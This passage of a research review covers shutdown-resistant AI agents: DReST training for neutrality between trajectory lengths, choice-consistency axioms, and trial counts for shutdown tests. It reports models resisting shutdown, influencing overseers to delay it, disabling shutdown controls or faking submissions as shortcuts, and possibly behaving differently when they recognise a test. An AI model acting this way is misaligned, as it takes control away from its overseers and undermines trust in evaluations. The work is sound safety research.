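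If an agent has several ways to resist shutdown, the limits on each add up. Suppose it has one way to allow shutdown and nine ways to resist, and it chooses each way of resisting at most 0.1% of the time when the only alternative is to allow shutdown. Under regularity, it resists at most 0.9% of the time when all ten options are available. Nine two-option tests are therefore enough to establish this limit for all 511 menus that include allowing shutdown and at least one way to resist.

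Results from larger menus are less informative about smaller ones. An agent might bribe an operator 30% of the time and never disable its shutdown button when both options are available. If the bribe is no longer available, the agent could disable the button 30% of the time without violating regularity.

Dasgupta and Pattanaik also discuss a stochastic version of the weak axiom, which applies to overlapping menus even when neither contains the other. Under this axiom, when the menu changes, the probability of choosing an option can increase by at most the total probability the agent gave to the options no longer available. Suppose that at one control panel an agent leaves the button alone 85% of the time, resists 5% of the time and takes some third option 10% of the time. If a different option replaces the third at another panel, the agent may resist at most 15% of the time there. Dasgupta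 and Pattanaik proved that this axiom implies regularity, and that the two are equivalent if the agent's choices are defined for every menu.

Even a low rate of resistance matters if the agent makes many decisions. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of resisting in each decision, independent of its other decisions, it has about a 63% chance of resisting at least once in 1,000 decisions.

### Training agents to choose between lengths at random

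Agents that satisfy POST should choose at random between trajectories of different lengths but reliably choose the better of two trajectories of the same length. Thornley and colleagues tested whether simple agents could learn to do this in gridworlds (small grids of squares). In their main example, the agent has four moves before it shuts down, or eight if it steps on a square that delays shutdown. The best coin it can reach in four moves is worth 2, and the best it can reach in eight is worth 3.

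The agent goes through the same gridworld many times in a row and cannot remember its earlier runs. Its reward for collecting a coin depends on how often it has already chosen the same trajectory length in that series:

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coin, and m is the most the agent could collect in a trajectory of the length it chose. i is the number of the current run, k is the number of available lengths, and a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the current length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, so the reward falls each time the agent repeats a length. The researchers call this reward Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST.

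Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent chose the short trajectory in its first two runs. In the third run, it gets 0.9 times the basic reward c/m for choosing the short trajectory again, and about 1.11 times for choosing the long one. Alternating between the lengths would earn a high reward, but the agent cannot do this because it does not know its earlier choices. The researchers proved that an agent maximizes its expected reward only if it chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible in each case.

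They used two measures:

- Neutrality is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l), where p(l) is the probability of choosing length l. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one.
- Usefulness is the average fraction of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Coins that it could have reached only in a longer trajectory do not count against it.

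Cullen and colleagues then used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 gridworlds, and tested them on 200 variants of designs not seen in training. In a revised version of *Towards shutdownable agents*, they also trained two language models on written choices between short and long trajectories, and tested them on new kinds of tasks. The table compares agents trained with DReST to agents trained on an ordinary reward. It compares the trained language models to the same models before DReST training.

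| Agent and test | Neutrality: comparison | Neutrality: DReST | Usefulness: comparison | Usefulness: DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agents, training gridworld | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| PPO, new gridworlds | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| A2C, new gridworlds | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, new tasks | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new tasks | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

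In a single gridworld, a Neutrality score of 0.75 means that the agent chooses one length about 79% of the time. The scores are averages across gridworlds, so an agent could also reach 0.75 by being perfectly neutral in three quarters of them and always choosing the same length in the rest. A score of 0.20 means that the agent chooses one length about 97% of the time. So even the simple agents with the ordinary reward lacked a preference by the literal definition, although they nearly always delayed shutdown.

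Cullen and colleagues were surprised that DReST made the neural networks more useful in new gridworlds. They suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from relying too much on details of the training gridworlds. Neutrality carried over to new gridworlds only when training was varied enough. In a shorter experiment, PPO agents that trained on 34 gridworlds scored 0.85 for Neutrality in training but 0.52 in new gridworlds. Agents that trained on all 976 scored 0.80 in both.

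### Whether the training reduces resistance

POST is meant to make agents unwilling to give anything up to change when they shut down. In an early test, Cullen and colleagues told a smaller Llama model that it had a 90% chance of shutting down early and collecting 21 coins, and a 10% chance of shutting down late and collecting 46. By influencing its human overseer, it could raise the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but it would then collect only 8 coins if it shut down early and 30 if it shut down late. Influencing the overseer gives more coins on average, 24.5 instead of 23.5, but fewer for each shutdown time. On 100 prompts like this, a model trained on an ordinary reward influenced the overseer 91% of the time, and a model trained with DReST did so 47% of the time.

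A rate of 47% is close to what an agent would get by choosing at random, so we cannot tell from this result whether the model had become neutral or just more random. The revised experiment gives better evidence. On 500 prompts offering the same kind of choice, DReST reduced the average probability of influencing shutdown from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. If training had only made the models more random, both rates would have moved towards 50%.

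The results depend heavily on the threshold. Before training, influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on 59% of the prompts for Qwen and 53% for Llama. After training, it was the most likely choice on fewer than 1% for Qwen and none for Llama. At a temperature of zero, the trained models would therefore almost never influence shutdown. But if they chose according to the measured probabilities, they would still influence it on about a quarter of the prompts. A neutral agent should never do so.

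Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so gave a higher score for every shutdown time, in which case a neutral agent should do it. Qwen responded more as intended. It favoured influencing shutdown in such cases, and was close to indifferent when doing so did not lower its score.

These experiments did not test consistency across menus. The tests of influence always offered two options, so applying the rates of 30% and 23% to larger menus requires assuming regularity. Both models are also small by current standards, and the researchers plan to test more capable agents on more realistic tasks.

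### Why an even split breaks Luce's axiom

Suppose an agent trained with DReST chooses evenly between a short trajectory and a long one, and is then offered a second long trajectory that is just as good as the first. The reward still favours an even split between the two lengths, so the agent should choose the short trajectory half the time and each long one a quarter of the time. The odds of choosing the short trajectory over the original long one change from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates Luce's axiom.

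| Menu | Chance of short: even split between lengths | Chance of short: Luce's axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Short, one long | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Short, two equally good long | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Short, ten equally good long | 1/2 | 1/11 |

An agent that followed Luce's axiom would become less likely to choose the short trajectory as the number of long ones grew. If there were ten ways to keep running and one way to shut down early, it would keep running 91% of the time. Developers who want agents to stay neutral about length should therefore not train them to satisfy Luce's axiom.

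The agent that splits evenly satisfies regularity, because adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. If the new option has a length that was not available before, every other length gets a smaller share of the probability. If it has the same length as an existing option, the two may share that length's probability, or the better one may take all of it.

Maximality alone does not guarantee this, because it does not fix how often the agent chooses each option. An agent could choose the short trajectory 50% of the time from the first menu and 90% of the time from the second and still satisfy Maximality.

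### Thorstad's objection about performance

Thorstad argues that training agents to satisfy POST makes them perform worse. Usefulness doesn't measure this loss, because it compares an agent only with others that chose the same length. If a short trajectory offers 2 coins and a long one offers 100, an agent that always chooses the long trajectory collects 100, while one that splits evenly collects 51 on average. Both get the maximum score for Usefulness. The loss grows without limit as the long trajectory becomes more valuable, although with two lengths the agent that splits evenly always gets at least half of the maximum.

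Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail. This is the same mistake as refusing to pay to protect a parked car. Thorstad thinks that longer trajectories are often better because an agent can do more good in them, and that developers should give up that good only if there is strong evidence that agents would otherwise resist shutdown.

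Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They did not use the total number of coins because an agent would then have to reliably choose the longer trajectory to get the best score, and an agent with that preference might resist shutdown.

Thornley had already partly answered the objection. Outside training, agents choose between lotteries, so they do not have to pick a length at random. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ acts as if it were certain it could not change its chance of being shut down at each step, so it can still make long-term plans, much as people do even though they know they will die.

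This answers the objection for most ordinary work, but not for cases where it would be useful for the agent to keep itself running. Suppose a cleaner is about to unplug an agent by mistake, and a short warning would save a week of work. A neutral agent will not give the warning if doing so takes any effort it could use for something else and only makes a later shutdown more likely. Developers could let people or other software protect against such accidents, but this would also have drawbacks. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure neutral agents' performance without adjusting for trajectory length.

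### How many trials a test needs

An agent that resists 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of never resisting in 3,000 independent trials, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So an experimenter who sees no resistance in 3,000 trials can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. Ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more, so repeating the test on every menu would take about 3 million trials.

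| Menus tested | Number of menus | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Every menu of two or more options | 1,013 | 3,039,000 |
| Every pair | 45 | 135,000 |
| Allowing shutdown paired with each of nine ways to resist | 9 | 27,000 |

If the agent satisfies regularity, the last row is enough to put an upper limit on the rate of resistance. To be 95% confident about all nine limits at once, an experimenter would need about 5,200 trials per pair, or 47,000 in total. The trials must also resemble the situations the agent will face, because three thousand repetitions of one prompt show little about how the agent responds to a different one.

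Regularity itself is harder to check when resistance is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an extra option raises the rate of resistance from 0.1% to 0.2%, an experimenter would need roughly 23,500 trials on each of the two menus. Testing regularity on everyday choices, where the agent takes each option often, requires far fewer trials, but an agent that is consistent in those choices might not be consistent about shutdown.

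If developers can see a model's internal scores, they can avoid most of this sampling. In their revised experiment, Cullen and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly, so a rate of 0.1% would be visible from a single prompt. This works when the model answers immediately with a single token. If it reasons first or takes a long series of actions, the probability of resisting depends on everything it might write or do along the way, so developers would again need many trials.

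### When the menu looks like a test

A choice between allowing shutdown and resisting it is an unusual menu, and a capable agent might recognize it as a test. Suppose an agent resists 0.05% of the time when it thinks a menu is a test and 5% of the time otherwise. If it thinks every two-option menu is a test, but only half of the ten-option menus are, it will resist about 2.5% of the time on the ten-option menus, fifty times its rate on the two-option menus. This violates regularity, so the agent's rate of resistance on the two-option menu is no longer an upper limit on its rate on larger menus.

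More trials with the same two options would not reveal the problem, because the agent would recognize the test every time. Experimenters could instead put the choice inside ordinary work. *ShutdownMod* (2026) aims to turn any trajectory into a shutdown evaluation, which could let experimenters test agents during their normal tasks.

Experimenters could also add harmless options to the two-option menu, such as continuing with the task or asking a question, until the menu resembles those the agent usually faces. Under regularity, the rate of resistance should stay the same or fall. If it rises, the original test understated the risk, whether the agent recognized the test or changed its behaviour for some other reason.

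## What tests of language models have found

Many tests of coherence in language models offer only two options at a time, so they cannot measure consistency across menus of different sizes. Two studies from 2026 added options to a menu and measured what changed.

### A third asset that nobody should want

In July 2026, Buchanan and Foster published tests of twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and seven models with public weights. Each model chose between two assets, described only by expected return and standard deviation, and answered with a single letter without reasoning first. Sometimes the researchers added a third asset with a lower return and higher risk than both others. An investor who wants high returns and low risk would never choose this third asset.

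They measured the effect of the third asset with an index:

index = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

Here D is the change in the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of choosing one original asset over the other. The index is 1 if the odds stay the same, as Luce's axiom requires. It is 2/3 if the odds double or halve, and it approaches 0 as the change grows. Average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. Among the proprietary models, GPT-4o had the lowest score, 0.301, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the highest, 0.802.

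A model can score low and still choose the same asset. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds. If the odds fall from 1,000 to 1 to about 65 to 1, the model still chooses its favourite more than 98% of the time. If the odds start out even, the same change means that the model chooses one asset about 94% of the time.

The models' rankings were much more stable than the strength of their preferences. When one of two assets had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. When two comparisons implied a ranking of three assets, the remaining comparison agreed with it in 86% of cases for Claude 4.5 Haiku and in at least 95% for every other model. Buchanan and Foster conclude that irrelevant options visibly affect a model's choices only when the model is nearly indifferent.

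A model's score also depends on how decisive the model is. One extra percentage point of expected return raises Gemma 4's log-odds by about 1.5, but Llama 3.1 8B's by about 0.04. The same shift in how a model values the assets therefore changes Gemma 4's odds much more. The last column of the table corrects for this by converting each change into the extra return that would have the same effect. The conversions are rough because they treat each average score as coming from one typical change.

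| Model | Index | Equivalent change in the odds | Equivalent extra return, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.122 | 15.4 times | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.322 | 5.2 times | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.327 | 5.1 times | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.644 | 2.1 times | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.763 | 1.6 times | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.824 | 1.4 times | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.920 | 1.2 times | 4.1 |

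By this measure, Gemma 4 has the smallest menu effect of the seven, although it has the worst score on the index.

Buchanan and Foster suggest that the changes in the odds are related to position bias. When the two assets were identical, most of the models strongly favoured one of the two letters. But the connection is loose, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had extreme position bias and a good score on the index, while Gemma 2 had little bias and a poor score.

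The index tests Luce's axiom, but the results are also relevant to regularity, the condition that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. If the third asset gets almost no probability, the probabilities of the other two still add up to nearly 1, so a clear change in the odds between them means that one has become more likely.

### Adding a label to a list

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (October 2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made almost 300,000 calls. In each call, Jev had to choose the label that best described a short text, such as a bank customer's question. The researchers compared the odds of the correct label over the strongest wrong one with and without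 a third label on the list.

Every kind of added label changed the odds by more than the usual variation between identical calls. In contested texts, where both original labels had a probability of at least 5%, the log-odds typically changed by 0.20 to 0.52, which multiplies or divides the odds by 1.2 to 1.7. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically changed the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23. Since the original labels together lost almost no probability, one of them must have become more likely, which is a small violation of regularity.

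Adding an unrelated, random or similar label changed Jev's top choice for 5% to 6% of the banking questions, and for 14% to 16% of the contested ones. A program that always takes the top label violates contraction consistency if an added label makes it switch between the original two. However, some of these switches would have happened anyway, because Jev often gives different answers to identical calls.

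When the added label was a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the top choice changed for 15% of the banking questions and 31% of the contested ones. Sometimes the new top choice was the paraphrase, which violates no consistency condition. On average, the probability of the correct label fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas Luce's axiom predicts a fall to about 49%. The paraphrase's probability came mainly from the answer it paraphrased, much as a second long trajectory's probability comes from the first when an agent splits its choices evenly between lengths. These averages satisfy regularity.

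The effect grew as the list got longer. With unrelated labels, the typical change in the log-odds was 0.26 for four options, 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255.

How much the list matters depends on how a system arrives at its probabilities. The typical change was 0.70 to 1.10 for a small Qwen model that read the whole list in its prompt, and at most 0.03 for Kev-4B, which scores each option separately. Rajput and colleagues also made Jev's scores almost independent of the list by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option, but Jev then chose the right label 8.7 percentage points less often. Developers can therefore build in menu-independence, though it may reduce accuracy. These tasks have correct answers, so the results show how a system's scores depend on the list, not how it weighs outcomes it might care about.

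### Decoys in people and in hiring

Irrelevant options affect people too. The best-known case is the decoy effect, which Joel Huber and colleagues studied in 1982. According to *Instructed to Bias* (2023), they first offered two options, each better in some respect, and then added a decoy that was worse in every respect than one of them but not the other. In an example from *Maximin Safety* (2015), 36% of people chose a Cross pen, but 46% did when the menu also included an unattractive pen. This violates regularity. Researchers have found similar effects in choices of cameras, restaurants and healthcare plans, and in honeybees and grey jays.

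*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more likely to choose a job candidate when the list also included a decoy, someone who was worse than that candidate in every respect but not worse than the rival in every respect. The first experiment found no such effect when GPT-4 was hiring a mechanical engineer, but one appeared when the researchers tried decoys with many different combinations of qualifications. In people, too, the effect can vanish or reverse if the decoy is poorly placed. Finding that one added option doesn't change a model's choices is therefore weak evidence that the model satisfies regularity.

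The direction of the effect also varies between systems. A decoy usually makes a model more likely to choose the option it resembles, but with Jev, adding a label similar to the wrong answer shifted the odds towards the correct one. Developers can't assume that an extra option will always change a model's caution in the same direction.

### Tests with two options

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues claimed that language models have coherent values, and that larger models are more coherent. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that the choices were mostly transitive and that a utility function could represent them. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar reply that anyone can fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that a better test is whether the function predicts new choices.

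Researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and paired every version with the same 30 comparison statements. A coherent model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one. Across 16 model configurations, choices over all seven versions met this standard only 59.5% of the time on average. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, met it 80.1% of the time. Yet when models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time.

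The standard is harsh because a single small dip is enough to fail. A model that chooses an outcome over the comparison statement 60% of the time, and a better version of that outcome 55% of the time, fails even though it favours both over the comparison statement and so has no cycle in its preferences. But a model that always chooses the comparison statement passes. Ajayi and colleagues also found that more desirable versions were usually chosen more often overall, so the models' choices were not just noise, and the results cast doubt on exact utilities more than on rough preferences.

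Larger models did not reliably pass more often. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini 54.1%. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.6% and 74.3%. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also found that models complied better with four axioms of expected utility theory when they reasoned first. One of these axioms is called independence, but it concerns mixing lotteries rather than adding options to a menu.

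Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether a model's answers to different kinds of question agree. In August 2026, they asked six models how much a user with certain tastes would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. They also asked how much one offer's price would have to change to make the user indifferent between it and another. For every model, no single set of dollar values could explain all the answers. Answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. These judgements concern a user's preferences and may differ from what the model would choose for itself.

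All these experiments use pairs or single items, so they test transitivity or agreement between questions, not contraction consistency, expansion consistency or regularity. In the main experiments of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models a choice between two products in an online shop and varied how the shop presented them. Showing a product first, or adding a line such as "best seller", moved people's choices by 4 to 10 percentage points and some models' choices far more. This raises a problem before any of the conditions above can be tested, because a choice function can't describe a model whose choice depends on such details unless those details count as part of the options.

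### Trading points against a shutdown

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) asked eight models to play a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and scored that many points. In one scenario, picking 3 also led to a shutdown, whose length ranged from 0 (no shutdown) to 10 (the longest imaginable). The other scenarios replaced the shutdown with deletion, human oversight, restricted capabilities or reduced computing power, or offered free time for picking 2. Each model played 50 times at every level.

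The researchers counted a trade-off as coherent if the model's choices changed substantially and in a steady direction as the level rose. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario qualified. Three involved deletion, one involved restricted capabilities and one involved reduced computing power. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up the extra point once the risk of deletion reached 50%.

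None of the five involved shutdown. In the shutdown scenario, four models showed weak trade-offs and four showed none. The fitted curve implies that GPT-4o took the 3 points only about 10% of the time even when the length was zero, so it seems to have reacted mainly to the mention of shutdown.

A model that always picks 3 may rank points above everything else, so the lack of a trade-off is not a sign of inconsistency. Claude Opus 4.1 made the same choice whatever the length of the shutdown, which is consistent with a ranking.

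The experiment did not test consistency across menus, because the menu always consisted of the same three numbers. If each length of shutdown were treated as a different third option, the weak axiom would forbid a model from always picking 1 at one length and always picking 2 at another. But Mikaelson and colleagues grouped 1 and 2 together in their main analysis, so their results do not show whether any model did this.

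They also repeated the game after telling the models that it was the final round. A model that avoided shutdown only to earn points in later rounds should have taken the 3 points more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices barely changed, and GPT-5 still responded to the length of the shutdown. Something else may therefore have led these models to avoid shutdown, though the repeat used only ten trials per level.

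### Instructions and blocked routes

The wording of a request can change behaviour more than an extra option does. When Schlatter and colleagues told Grok 4 that the instruction to allow shutdown took priority over all others, its rate of resistance fell from 72% to 2%. This change of about 4.8 in the log-odds is larger than the change of about 2.7 that the dominated asset caused in Gemma 4. Telling Grok 4 instead that the instruction applied even if shutdown interfered with the task reduced the rate only to 67%, Thorstad reports. Experimenters who compare option sets should therefore change as little of the wording as possible, or they may mistake the effect of an instruction for the effect of an option.

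*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) comes closer to changing the option set. It reports tests of ten models on seven office and computing tasks. Each task had an approved route and a shortcut, such as disabling shutdown controls or taking another team's budget, that usually broke the rules. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it, but with 168 runs each, their true rates could still be as high as about 1.8%.

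When the approved route worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the approved route, the number rose to 37 of 210. Blocking the route in effect removed an option, although the models could still try the approved tools. The increase is consistent with regularity, which allows the remaining options to become more likely when one is removed. But testing the models only with the approved route open would have underestimated the later rate by a factor of about nine.

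In three tasks with the approved route blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When the researchers added the option of completing the task by reporting the blockage, the models took the shortcut in 4 of 18. Regularity predicts this drop, but a reminder to report problems and a clear statement of the rule each also reduced the number to 4 without adding an option.

One of the three tasks involved a computer that was about to shut down permanently. Neither model took the shortcut in that task after any of these changes. But the shortcut included faking a submission as well as interfering with the shutdown, so the result does not measure resistance to shutdown alone.

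### Whether violations free agents from the theorems

Thornley's theorems assume menu-independence, so they do not predict that a model that violates it will resist shutdown. Most of the violations in the portfolio results are of Luce's axiom, which the theorems do not assume, so the prediction can still apply to these models. Menu-independence restricts which of two lotteries an agent prefers, but not how strongly. A model that favours one asset by 1,000 to 1 on one menu and by 65 to 1 on another violates Luce's axiom, but it prefers the same asset on both menus, as menu-independence requires.

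Menu-independence fails only if the preference reverses, appears or disappears, which is unlikely when the agent has a strong reason to resist. Suppose a model choosing between preventing a button press and leaving the button alone prevents the press 99% of the time. If adding another option lowers the log-odds of prevention over leaving the button alone by 1, the model still prevents the press in about 97% of the cases where it picks one of those two actions. The theorem would not strictly apply to this model's choice probabilities, but its prediction would be nearly right.

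Even a complete reversal would mean only that the theorem no longer determines what the agent does, not that the agent is safe. A menu effect could make an agent leave the button alone, but it could equally make an agent that had been leaving it alone start to interfere. Developers would need evidence about the direction of the effect, and the studies of decoys and of Jev found effects in opposite directions.

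### Whether small tests remain reliable

The tests of Jev and of hiring decisions show that trained models can violate regularity, so a model may resist shutdown more often on larger menus than in a two-option test.

The table shows how far the rate could rise if an extra option shifted the log-odds towards resistance but received almost no probability itself. The first two shifts are about the size of Jev's response to a paraphrase and to a list of 255 labels. The largest shift is about the size of Gemma 4's response to the dominated asset.

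| Rate of resistance with two options | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.27% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 15% | 23% | 62% |
| 40% | 52% | 64% | 91% |

If the chance of resisting rises from 0.1% to 0.27% per decision, resistance is still fairly rare, but the chance of resisting at least once in 1,000 independent decisions rises from about 63% to about 93%. The figures for rare resistance are the least certain, because Rajput and colleagues measured shifts only when both labels were reasonably likely. A rare choice might shift by less or by more.

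### When resisting costs only a little

Thornley's proposal relies on agents that allow shutdown whenever resisting has even a slight disadvantage. But the portfolio models' preferences were weaker when less was at stake. If a trained agent's preferences also work this way, a slight disadvantage will leave it close to indifferent, and an irrelevant option could then reverse its choice.

Suppose each unit of penalty for resisting shutdown raises the log-odds of allowing it rather than resisting by 0.5, and an extra option lowers them by 0.6. With a penalty of one unit, the agent allows shutdown 62% of the time when its only options are to allow or resist. When the extra option is added, it allows shutdown in 48% of the cases where it chooses one of those two. With a penalty of five units, adding the option lowers the figure only from 92% to 87%.

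The language models that Cullen and colleagues trained to be neutral may face this problem. After training, Qwen's average probability of influencing its shutdown was 30%. On a prompt with exactly that probability, raising the log-odds by 0.85 would bring the probability to 50%, and raising them further would reverse the model's choice even at a temperature of zero. A shift of 0.85 is larger than the typical effect of one added label on Jev, but within the range that Rajput and colleagues found for the small Qwen model that read its options from a list.

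Experimenters could measure how adding options changes the penalty needed to keep a model from resisting shutdown. On a menu with only two options, they could raise the penalty until the model allowed shutdown in, say, 99.9% of trials, then add other options and find the penalty that gives the same rate. In the portfolio tests, the dominated asset had about the same effect as 2 to 7 percentage points of expected return. If an extra option had a similarly large effect on a choice about shutdown, a penalty that was just high enough in the two-option test would be too low on the larger menu.
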